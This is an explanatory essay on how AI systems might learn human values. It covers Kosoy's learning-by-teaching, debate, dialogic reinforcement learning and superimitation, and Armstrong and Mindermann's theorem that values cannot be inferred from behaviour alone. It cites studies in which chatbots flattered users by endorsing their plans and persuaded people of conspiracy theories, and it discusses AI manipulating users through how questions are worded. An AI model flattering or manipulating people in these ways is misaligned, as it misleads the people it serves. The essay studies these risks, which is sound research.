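How well people tell good advice from bad depends heavily on whether they learn the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an advisor. Some participants had a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

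| | Persuaded by the helpful chatbot | Persuaded by the unhelpful chatbot | Chance that a chatbot is helpful, given that a person took its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% | 76% |
| Participants did not see it | 38% | 48% | 44% |

The last column shows what a machine could conclude if it started with even odds that it was a good advisor. People taking the advice is useful evidence that the advice is good if they see the correct answers, and no evidence if they don't. Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two chatbots when people didn't see the answers, so the 44% is not a sign that people prefer bad advice. Participants also tended to start out trusting and to lose trust only when they saw mistakes.

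The same weakness appears in more practical settings. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and machine judgement on 10 datasets, including medical diagnosis. In one, a person accepts or rejects the machine's advice. In the other, the person and the machine judge separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Separate judgement was more accurate on all 10 datasets because people were not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect.

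Learning by teaching gives the operator some feedback, since the operator sees what happens after acting. That is enough for growing tomatoes, where the effects of a bad suggestion show up within a season. But when the operator is choosing a career, the results may take years to appear, and the operator never sees how the alternative would have gone.

Personal advice is closer to what LBT is for. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice. They reported following high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, but their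 well-being was by then no better than the control group's.

An LBT machine that took these reports at face value would infer that most of its advice was good. That could be right, since people value more than well-being, and sound career advice may not make anyone happier within three weeks. But it seems more likely that many people followed the advice because it sounded sensible. Even in the control group, where the chatbot had no instructions to give advice, 59.5% reported following some. The reports also cover only a few weeks, whereas Kosoy has permanent change in mind.

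People can also be hard to sway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Participants who first discussed the decision with a chatbot offered £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another person offered £28.30, and those who discussed it with nobody offered £30.40. The differences were not significant. This is reassuring about corruption, because a short conversation did not shift what people were willing to give.

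However, the chatbot barely tested them. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but in conversation the amounts it suggested averaged only £37. A machine that mostly agrees with people's plans learns little more than it would by watching them, so an LBT machine would have to suggest things people weren't already going to do.

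There is also evidence that people consider the reasons given for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom followed an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified. Considering the reasons protects people against clumsy manipulation, but less against a machine that can always find a good argument.

### True arguments for one side only

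A machine limited to advice that humans could give can still be one-sided. Kosoy pointed out in 2019 that it could present every argument for a position and none against it.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to move to another city, and there are three good reasons to go and four to stay. Each reason to go doubles the odds that moving is right for them, and each reason to stay halves them. Starting from even odds, someone who hears all seven should conclude that there is a 33% chance that moving is right. Someone who hears only the three reasons to go, and doesn't suspect there are others, will put the chance at 89%. All three reasons are true, and the neighbour might have given any of them.

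An AI's arguments can shift real people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the model was instructed to argue for the theory, belief rose by an average of 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another study, the model was also instructed to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and belief rose by only 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. A rule against lying therefore helps a lot, but it leaves some room to mislead by choosing which facts to present.

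After the conversations without the accuracy rule, having a second instance of the model correct the false claims also helped, and belief fell below its starting level.

### The debate version

Kosoy borrowed from AI debate to guard against one-sided advice. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. Kosoy made debate part of the model of the human.

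| Approach | When the person is assumed to act near-optimally |
|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | When acting alone |
| Original LBT | After optimal advice |
| LBT with debate | After a debate in which at least one of the two sides gives optimal advice |

The debate assumption rules out an operator who follows every suggestion, because no one can follow two sides that disagree. An operator who always picked the first speaker would be wrong whenever the second gave the better advice.

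No debate has to take place. The designers build the assumption into the machine's prior, so that the machine considers only hypotheses on which people respond well to such debates. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The machine could write both sides of a debate itself and send the whole text to the operator as advice.
2. On every hypothesis it considers, a debate with at least one optimal side would lead the operator to act near-optimally.
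3. The machine therefore has at least one good option, and it will choose something else only if it expects an even better result under the same assumption.

Kosoy thinks this applies to any scheme with several AI systems. If someone can prove the scheme safe under certain assumptions, a single system with those assumptions in its prior should do roughly as well.

The machine doesn't need to know which side is right. If it thinks a person values either cake or fruit, one side can argue for cake and the other for fruit, so one of them gives optimal advice whichever is true. This becomes harder with many candidate reward functions. The machine could stage a knockout tournament, since the true candidate should win every debate it enters, but some rounds would pair two wrong candidates, and the assumption doesn't cover how people react to those.

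Kosoy compares debate with interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In a standard interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover can convince it of a false one. Debate guarantees only that the verifier reaches the right conclusion if at least one of two provers is honest.

That is enough to settle very hard questions. Suppose two chess programs disagree about whether White can force a win within 40 moves. They play the position out, with the program that predicted a win playing White. If the correct program plays perfectly, it gets the result it predicted, and the judge only needs to recognise checkmate. The same method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe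 that this class is much larger than NP. So in principle, debate can help a person judge questions whose complete answers would be too long to check.

### How well people judge debates

Real judges get some of the promised benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI advisor that was right half the time. The combined results for each case are as follows.

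| What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single advisor who was right | 62% | 84% |
| A single advisor who was wrong | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

The top row is the closest test of the original LBT assumption, and people did fairly well with good advice. The middle row shows the danger of relying on that assumption. Only 49% of the judges who were right at first were still right after hearing a single advisor argue for the wrong answer. Debate removed most of that danger, but judges were right less often than when they heard only correct advice. With debate, they still got three claims in ten wrong, which is too many to call their judgments near-optimal.

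A larger experiment on less familiar topics found a similar pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advisor made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started 10 points lower, so although it gained 16.3 points, it finished only 8.8 points ahead.

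Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more reliable answers from the same debates. Judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, and combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. An LBT machine could similarly give more weight to confident responses. Voting is less useful to the machine because combining votes can correct mistakes about shared facts but can't reveal what one particular person values.

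These results may well change as machines improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people check AI systems. They concluded that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. This may matter less for value learning, because the machine doesn't yet know what the person likes. But people also need facts to work out which action serves their values, and their advantage in factual knowledge does shrink.

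Theorists have tried to make debate work with judges who are sometimes wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, analyses a form of debate in which one side can win only with an argument that survives errors in a fraction ε of human judgements. One reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and whoever applies the method has to supply both rates.

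The reader's objection is especially serious for LBT. The experiments with human judges could measure accuracy because they used factual questions with known answers. To test Kosoy's assumption, researchers would have to check whether a debate leads people to act on what they really value, so they would already need to know the values that LBT is supposed to learn.

One result suggests that behaviour may be a better guide than stated beliefs. In their last study, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. Models that argued for the theory changed beliefs about as much as models that argued against it, apart from GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for it. But the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against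 it and rose by at most 9 points after arguments for it, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they do in public than about what they believe, which would help a machine that learns from actions. However, the study measured stated intentions about mock posts, and people may be less careful with advice that affects only themselves.

### Flaws that a person may have

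LBT also suggests an answer to a more basic question: how irrational can someone be and still have definite values? Kosoy allows for three flaws:

- Limited models: there are possibilities that the person never considers. Every real agent has this flaw to some degree, and advice can partly make up for it.
- Corruption at a low rate: some events make a person irreversibly lose their rationality or their original values. These events have to be rare as long as nobody interferes.
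- Noise: the person's behaviour is partly random, so that only their most likely course of action is rational, as with the advisor in DIRL.

The condition on corruption depends on a person's surroundings as well as on the person. Kosoy imagines someone sending a complete copy of a human brain to aliens in a universe with different physics. The aliens could give it almost any values by choosing its environment, and they couldn't know which environment was the normal one. Kosoy concludes that a person's values depend partly on context, so even a perfect brain scan would not be enough to find them.

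Noise raises a different problem, because whether behavior looks random depends on how well the observer can predict it. A shopper's lapses may seem random to a friend but follow hunger and payday closely enough for a machine to predict them. If the machine can predict every lapse, it can no longer treat them as noise. Kosoy tentatively proposes interpreting the person through a simpler model, in which those lapses still count as random.

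Kosoy thinks these three flaws may cover nearly all human irrationality. Alice, who put off her paper until the last day, fits this account reasonably well. Suppose someone advises her to agree on weekly deadlines with a colleague, and she starts finishing early and keeps the habit. That would be good evidence that she cared about the work all along and hadn't known how to get it done.

Bob, the smoker who would refuse a perfectly effective treatment, is a harder case for LBT. If good advice doesn't change his behaviour either, the machine can conclude that he values smoking, which people who know him might dispute. Or it can count his addiction as corruption that happened before the machine arrived, in which case his response to advice no longer reveals his original values. In 2019 Kosoy suggested another way to model people whose preferences shift, in which each person has a separate reward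 function in every situation and their life is a game between these different selves. Under that model, the walker gives in at the donut shop because the self at the shop wants something different from the self who set out, not because of a random mistake. Someone still has to decide how much weight each self gets.

Much of this remains informal. Kosoy has proved regret bounds for delegation, but the 2018 and 2019 proposals for LBT contain none.

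| Part of the proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Regret bounds for DIRL and DRL | Proved |
| Debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if at least one side is honest | Follows from a short standard argument |
| A single machine can do as well as a debate between two | Proof sketch |
| LBT with its three modes | Described in words, without a regret bound |
| Which advice a human "could" give | Not defined |
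| The three flaws cover human irrationality | Conjecture |

A regret bound for LBT would need a precise definition of permissible advice and a limit on how often people act wrongly after a debate. If the COVID-19 judges are typical, that limit can't be close to zero, so the proof would also have to show that the machine can learn from people who are wrong nearly a third of the time. The machine could average out random mistakes over many responses, so they would only slow its learning. But if people tend to repeat the same mistakes, more data would make the machine more confident in the wrong values.

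## Asking the person, or deriving values from a theory of agency

Learning by teaching still relies on behaviour as evidence. Kosoy has also proposed two approaches that depend less on how well people act. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the machine asks the person what they believe and want. In physicalist superimitation, the machine applies a mathematical definition of an agent to the person to work out which goal they are pursuing.

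### Questions in a formal language

Kosoy described dialogic reinforcement learning in 2019, a year after LBT, and at the time considered it the most promising approach to alignment. The description contains no direct argument against demonstration or LBT. DIRL needs an advisor whose most likely action is always the best one, and LBT needs people who act well once they have good advice. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the user doesn't have to act well at all, as long as they can answer enough of the machine's questions.

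The aim is for the machine to do nearly as well, in the long run, as an agent that started out knowing everything the user knows, including what the user knows about their own values. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report from 2023, Kosoy argues that the machine can do better than the user even though success is measured by the user's beliefs, because it starts from those beliefs and later sees evidence that the user hasn't seen. It can also do more calculation. A chess player may believe that the best move is the one a deep enough search would find, but be unable to run that search. A more powerful machine could run it and act on the player's belief.

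Each question is a formal expression about the machine's model of the world, which covers the effects of actions, the user's values, and anything that could corrupt the user. It might ask how probable an event is, or how much reward to expect from a plan. Hardly anyone could read such a question, so the machine adds an annotation in ordinary language. The exchange has three steps:

1. The machine sends the formal question with its annotation, and tries to convince the user that the annotation is accurate.
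2. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation.
3. If the user accepts it and knows the answer, they give it.

The second step is difficult because the user can't read the formula, so they can't compare the annotation with it. Kosoy proposes that the machine and the user build a shared vocabulary, defining each new concept using examples or concepts they both already understand. The machine would also write a case against its own annotation, as in a debate.

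A cleverly worded question might also manipulate the user. To guard against this, Kosoy uses quantilization, which means picking at random from the best few per cent of some ordinary collection of options instead of always taking the very best. Suppose one in a million ordinary questions is manipulative. Even if all of those rank near the top, picking from the best 1% gives a manipulative question with a probability of at most

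0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001.

That is a small risk for one question, but over 1,000 questions it could add up to nearly 10%. Kosoy expects the machine to learn which questions are harmful and avoid them. The safeguard works only if useful questions are much more common than manipulative ones. If useful questions were also one in a million, the machine would have to pick from the best millionth of questions, and the bound would offer no protection.

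Kosoy allows for users who refuse to answer, contradict themselves or change their minds. If a user can't answer some questions, the guarantee can compare the machine with an agent that knows only the answers the machine could have obtained. If two answers conflict, the machine explains the conflict and asks the user to resolve it.

### A small game of asking and acting

Kosoy later reduced the idea to a game that is simple enough to prove theorems about. In each round, the machine either takes an action, which earns between 0 and 1 and ends the game, or sends the user a query with an annotation. Kosoy labels the possible results of a query good, bad and ugly:

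- Good: the user answers with a number, which is the average value, according to their beliefs, of whatever the query asks about.
- Bad: the user gives no answer, and the game continues.
- Ugly: the query ruins everything, and the game ends with a reward of zero.

A hypothesis is a set of beliefs that the user might hold about the rewards and about which queries are safe. The machine doesn't know which hypothesis is right, but it should earn nearly as much reward as it would if it did, while asking few questions.

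Suppose the machine is booking a holiday and considers two hypotheses equally likely.

| User's beliefs | Expected reward from the mountains | Expected reward from the coast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the machine books without asking, either trip earns 0.6 on average. The only query available asks how much reward the user expects from the mountains. An answer of 0.9 means that the user holds beliefs A, and 0.3 means B. The machine then books the better trip and earns 0.85 on average, so an answer is worth 0.25. If the user answers with probability p and the query is ruinous with probability u, asking earns

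0.6 + 0.25p − 0.6u

on average. The machine should ask if an answer is more than 2.4 times as likely as ruin. The annotation affects both probabilities. The table assumes that they are the same under A and B.

| What the machine does | Chance of an answer | Chance of ruin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | – | – | 0.60 |
| Sends the formula with no explanation | 10% | 0% | 0.63 |
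| Explains the question plainly | 90% | 1% | 0.82 |
| Wraps the question in a long sales pitch | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |

The user's beliefs determine everything in this calculation, including the chance of ruin. If a user wrongly thinks that no sales pitch could sway them, the last option will count as safe under any guarantee based on their beliefs. Kosoy presented the game as a research problem and asked which further assumptions would lead to useful bounds, but did not supply a bound.

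### What the answers assume about people

The game also has a model of the human, but it concerns what people say rather than what they do. The model assumes that the user has definite beliefs, understands the query and answers truthfully.

The last assumption matters most in the holiday example. Someone who feels they ought to enjoy the mountains might answer 0.9 whatever they expect. The machine would then be certain that the mountains were the right choice and book them every time, averaging 0.6, which is no better than if it hadn't asked.

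It is also unclear whether people have the beliefs the machine needs to ask about, such as what would happen if it did one thing or another, including things no person could do. Kosoy suggests treating the user as someone choosing which program the machine should run, and asking what they would expect to follow from each choice. People may also answer ordinary questions differently depending on the order in which they hear them. Kosoy argues that if someone's beliefs fit several interpretations equally well, any of them is good enough. That seems reasonable for small differences. But if one order leads to a week in the mountains and another to a week on the coast, the machine has in effect chosen the user's holiday through the order of its questions.

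Kosoy uses the term "linguistic agent" for the kind of person this approach needs, and finds it plausible that only linguistic agents have values definite enough to extend to situations far from their usual lives. If so, people would need to be able to discuss their values to have values in the full sense, and asking would be more than a convenient way to learn them.

Language models have made the informal half of the exchange much easier. For example, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to ask clarifying questions over several turns, and describes related work that chooses the question expected to be most informative. But asking fluent questions solves only part of Kosoy's problem. A chatbot that asks "Would you prefer somewhere quiet?" still has to interpret the reply, whereas in dialogic reinforcement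 learning the formal question fixes what the answer means.

In 2021 Kosoy proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, a scheme in which the person answers much simpler questions. The person works on a long task and regularly forecasts how likely they are to succeed or fail within the next hour, day or month if they carry on alone. The machine can act in the person's place, and it learns which actions tend to improve the forecasts and takes them more often. The scheme assumes that the forecasts are well calibrated. This is easier to test than most assumptions about people, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, a check that isn't available for a person's answers about their own values.

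Kosoy also suggested a precaution in case the human model is wrong. The machine would assign a small probability to the hypothesis that all its assumptions are mistaken and that it should shut down immediately. It would shut down once it thought it likely enough that the user would confirm this hypothesis if asked, either now or at any later time before something corrupted them. Kosoy points out that this would not help if the user would realise the mistake only after a catastrophe. The precaution also needs a small human model of its own, because the machine must assume that the user understands this one question perfectly.

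### Finding the goal behind behaviour

Physicalist superimitation doesn't require anyone to answer questions. "Superimitation" means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goal much better than that agent does. Kosoy contrasts this with most IRL research, which aims to match the demonstrator or to improve on them only by removing noise.

The machine first needs a rule for deciding which goal a policy is pursuing. Competence alone isn't enough, because any policy is perfect at the goal of behaving exactly as it does. Kosoy therefore subtracts the complexity of the goal. Let U be a candidate utility function, which gives each possible history a number. In the version where the agent's initial beliefs are known, the score of a policy π is

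score(π, U) = K(π′) − K(U).

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and π′ is the simplest policy that achieves U at least as well as π. The highest score π reaches across all U measures how much of an agent π is, and the U that gives this score is the best candidate for π's goal.

Here are some invented figures for a strong chess player whose own policy takes 60,000 bits to describe.

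| Candidate goal | Length of the goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 2,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Lose at chess | 2,000 | 100 | −1,900 |
| Make exactly the moves this player makes | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

Winning has the highest score because the goal has a short description and the player's skill is hard to match. Losing has a negative score because a program that resigns at once is better at losing than the player is.

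One reader of the status report pointed out that a program for explicit optimisation can be very short. With unlimited time, a few lines of code could play perfect chess by trying every continuation, which would reduce the 50,000 in the table to almost nothing. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version as a toy model. A realistic model would have to count computing time as well as program length.

Another reader gave a counterexample to Kosoy's conjecture that perfect behaviour determines the goal, apart from its scale. If a strange position in the board game Go were worth −1.01 instead of −1, and the best strategy never led there, nobody could tell from the play. The film viewer who watches only thrillers presents the same difficulty. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true.

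Kosoy expects that the machine can infer a goal exactly only from a perfect agent, whose performance it could not improve on. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy's preferred remedy is to give the machine faster computing hardware than the person has.

### Finding the person

Before a machine can score a person's policy, it has to know what counts as the person. Their inputs could be the light reaching the retina or the signals arriving at the cortex, and their outputs might or might not include inner speech. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves these decisions to the mathematics. Kosoy's physicalist theory treats the universe as running certain computations, and the agency score then identifies which of them are agents. For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine

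1. finds all the agents,
2. identifies the user among them, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one, and
3. infers the user's utility function.

The machine then chooses the policy with the highest average utility, using the inferred user's utility function for each hypothesis.

Kosoy uses cause and effect to identify the user as the agent that affects the machine, and is affected by it, most quickly and directly. For example, the machine might start up in a room with one person, who can read everything on its screen while a camera shows the machine what they do. The machine would serve only the goals the person had before it began to influence them. The room must not contain a second agent.

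In the discussion of *the hard core of alignment is robustifying rl*, one participant argues that it is nearly impossible to specify mathematically which human a machine should serve, and challenges others to write a formula for their favourite person. Kosoy's room is an attempt to specify the person through their relation to the machine, but it isn't yet a formula. One reply in the discussion is that language models understand ordinary language, so a designer could describe the person in words, but further training for reward may change how the model interprets them.

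### Is a definition of agency a human model?

Kosoy's score doesn't refer to human beings. It has no β or list of biases, and it doesn't require people to be nearly optimal. A chess player who often blunders still gets a high score for "win at chess" if no simple program plays as well.

But when a machine uses the score to learn values, the score serves as a model of the human. K(π′) measures how well the behaviour fits a goal, much as the likelihood does in Bayes' rule, and K(U) penalises complicated goals, as a prior would. This method assumes that people value whatever they pursue most skilfully, after allowing for the complexity of the goal. That rules out the contrary cake-eater by definition, since someone who reliably takes cake is good at getting cake. The method would probably also conclude that Bob, the smoker who would refuse a perfectly effective treatment, values cigarettes,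 because a goal that includes smoking takes only a little longer to describe and fits far more of what he does.

Kosoy would reply that the score applies to more than Bob's visible behaviour. In this theory, an agent is a program, so the machine takes into account what Bob would do in every situation, and perhaps some of his thoughts. That would help if Bob would quit after enough reflection. If he wouldn't, the definition would still conflict with the judgement of the people who know him, and no more data about Bob would settle which is right.

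Kosoy thinks the common objection that humans aren't coherent agents and have no utility function misses the point of alignment, because anyone asking which AI would be good for people already assumes that people have values and can make choices based on them. Kosoy compares this with the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Kosoy adds that people often change irrational behaviour once they learn about it, which suggests that it didn't reflect their preferences.

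This is a good argument for using some model in which people have values, but it doesn't show that this definition finds the right values. The sun example works because every sensible way of drawing the sun's edge puts its centre in almost the same place, whereas sensible accounts of Bob give opposite answers.

The status report also leaves open whether a machine should model the user as an agent who reasons about the world from outside it or as one who understands themselves as part of the physical world. In the original theory, an agent of the second type could not object to a computation being run, so the machine might ignore part of a person's values, such as a wish to prevent simulated suffering. Kosoy has since reported what seems to be a satisfactory solution, but the choice between the two models shows that not every decision about people follows from the mathematics.

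Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has reviewed Kosoy's programme, thinks the programme is great work but questions whether powerful AI systems will resemble the Bayesian agents in the theory. Many learning algorithms don't seem to weigh hypotheses. Kosoy replies that any reasonable learning algorithm must perform well relative to some natural prior, even if nobody has yet worked out which one. The same reply could apply to people, who might act as if they had a prior and a utility function without calculating with either, though psychologists would have to find out whether they do.

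Kosoy has since renamed the proposal computational superimitation (COSI). In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests that aligning a full superintelligence this way may be easier than aligning a deliberately restricted system. One critic worries that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hopes that its developers won't decide on their own that they have solved alignment and start building. Kosoy does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions with scaled-down models and against physics, evolutionary biology and cognitive science. Even then, Kosoy would do so only if others were about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

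## Whether the human model can be learned from behaviour

Every approach so far requires a designer to make an assumption about people. In much of machine learning, rules learned from data have replaced rules written by hand. A machine might learn the human model in the same way, by watching a person for long enough.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine cannot learn the human model from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

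### Opposite values, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner is the human model in its most general form, because it covers everything about how the person's values lead to what they do, including their biases. The machine observes the person's policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R.

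Suppose a person always takes cake over fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the rewards are | Any | Cake |

Suppose a machine has to learn only whether cake or fruit is better for a person. There are two possible reward functions and four possible planners: rational, anti-rational, always cake and always fruit. That makes eight pairs. Seeing the person take cake rules out four of them, but cake is better in two of the remaining pairs and fruit is better in the other two. If the machine started with equal belief in all eight pairs, it still assigns a 50% probability to the person valuing cake more.

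The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is immediate, because one such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine has the person's complete policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. An anti-rational planner with reversed rewards makes the same choice in each situation as a rational planner with the original rewards.

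Ordinary IRL is ambiguous too, but less seriously. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the machine knows the person follows the maximum causal entropy model, unlimited data identify the reward function except for shaping. Shaping means adding a bonus for arriving somewhere and taking it back, adjusted for discounting, when the person leaves. A driver who gains five points on entering a junction and loses them on leaving it has no reason to change route. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if the machine observes the person in environments that differ enough, the reward function it infers also works in new ones, even if it can't identify the function fully. Observing several environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity when the planner is unknown, because the reversed pair fits in every environment.

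If the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. For example, suppose one of cake and fruit is worth a unit more than the other, but the machine doesn't know which. If it serves each half the time, it loses half a unit per meal on average, and if it always serves the same one, it loses either nothing or a whole unit per meal.

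### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. An indifferent planner looks like the sort of contrived theory that this principle should reject. A machine could apply the principle by halving a pair's starting probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the pair.

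Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't remove the problem. They consider three pairs that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of a person's values, and call them degenerate:

- An indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The planner contains a complete copy of the policy, and the person wants nothing.
- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Every slip is then exactly what the person wanted.
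- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward function reversed. Everything the person does is then what they least wanted.

The proof compares the length of these pairs with the length of any other pair that fits:

1. Take any pair (p, R) that fits. Running p on R gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with one short instruction added.
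2. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where c is the length of the added instructions.

If a planner p and a reward function R together fit a person's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that flips the sign of the rewards before it plans. Flipping a sign takes very few bits, so even if a machine found the right account of someone's values, the exact opposite would be about as simple. Which of the two was shorter could depend on the programming language.

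The theorem places the degenerate pairs within c bits of the simplest pair. The wider argument also requires a reasonable pair to be longer than the degenerate ones, which remains unproved. Each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the reasonable pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, the machine would favour the reasonable pair by about a million to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer, because it must contain information that the policy doesn't. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people are willing to pay. In a well-known experiment, the number was the last digits of each participant's social security number. The policy records what each person would pay in each case. A reasonable pair must also specify how much of each price is bias, and why the bias seems stronger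 for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and individuals, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

This makes the conjecture plausible, but nobody can prove it without a formal definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would solve most of the original problem.

Other versions of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalising slow programs, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

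Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out any method that relies only on behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. But a designer may have to supply much less than a complete planner. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let a machine infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable, and no observation of behaviour could confirm them.

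Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is a normative assumption, and so is Kosoy's agency score. The score rejects all three degenerate pairs. Wanting nothing scores about zero because any simple policy achieves it. Wanting to do exactly what one does also scores about zero, as in the chess example. The reversed goal scores far below zero because it takes just as long to describe and any policy would achieve it at least as well. This is an advantage over plain simplicity, although the score may still misjudge someone like Bob, the smoker.

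### Knowing everything a person would do

Christiano had made a related argument informally, using the "easy goal inference problem", in which the machine already has a table of everything a person would do. Suppose the table shows that a chess player in a certain position castles 70% of the time and attacks 30% of the time. The machine can copy those frequencies perfectly. To play better than the player, it has to know which move is the mistake, and the table doesn't show that. In chess, the machine can work this out because the rules define winning, but most of life has no such written definition.

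Christiano adds that the usual machine learning methods can't fill this gap. They improve a model by comparing its predictions with data, but two models can make identical predictions and still classify different actions as mistakes.

Christiano thinks that looking instead for a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely yield something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. Progress in cognitive science might produce a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

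Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is about right. Driving from one place to another is one example, and the route recommendations in Google Maps support this. He doubts that the exception extends to designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where the consequences spread widely and experts disagree about which past decisions were mistakes.

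A reader of the essay suggested that when a preference is unclear, the machine could fall back on preserving the person's ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. This seems a sensible precaution, but it is another normative assumption, and the machine would still have to identify when a person is choosing for themselves.

### Assumptions that people already share

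People routinely judge each other's mistakes, and their judgements often agree. If a friend locks themselves out, for example, people assume it was an accident and not what the friend wanted. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A machine might be able to use the same assumptions.

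One option is to look inside the person, since the theorem covers only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent is betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches the bet and the players compare cards. She might want the money and call because her cards make her expect to win. Or she might be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and call because his confidence makes her expect to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Anyone who could see how she judged her chances would know which was true, because she relies on her cards in one case and on his confidence in the other.

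This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure stands for. A variable in a computer program might have a name like "cards", but a brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what its activity represents, which takes further assumptions.

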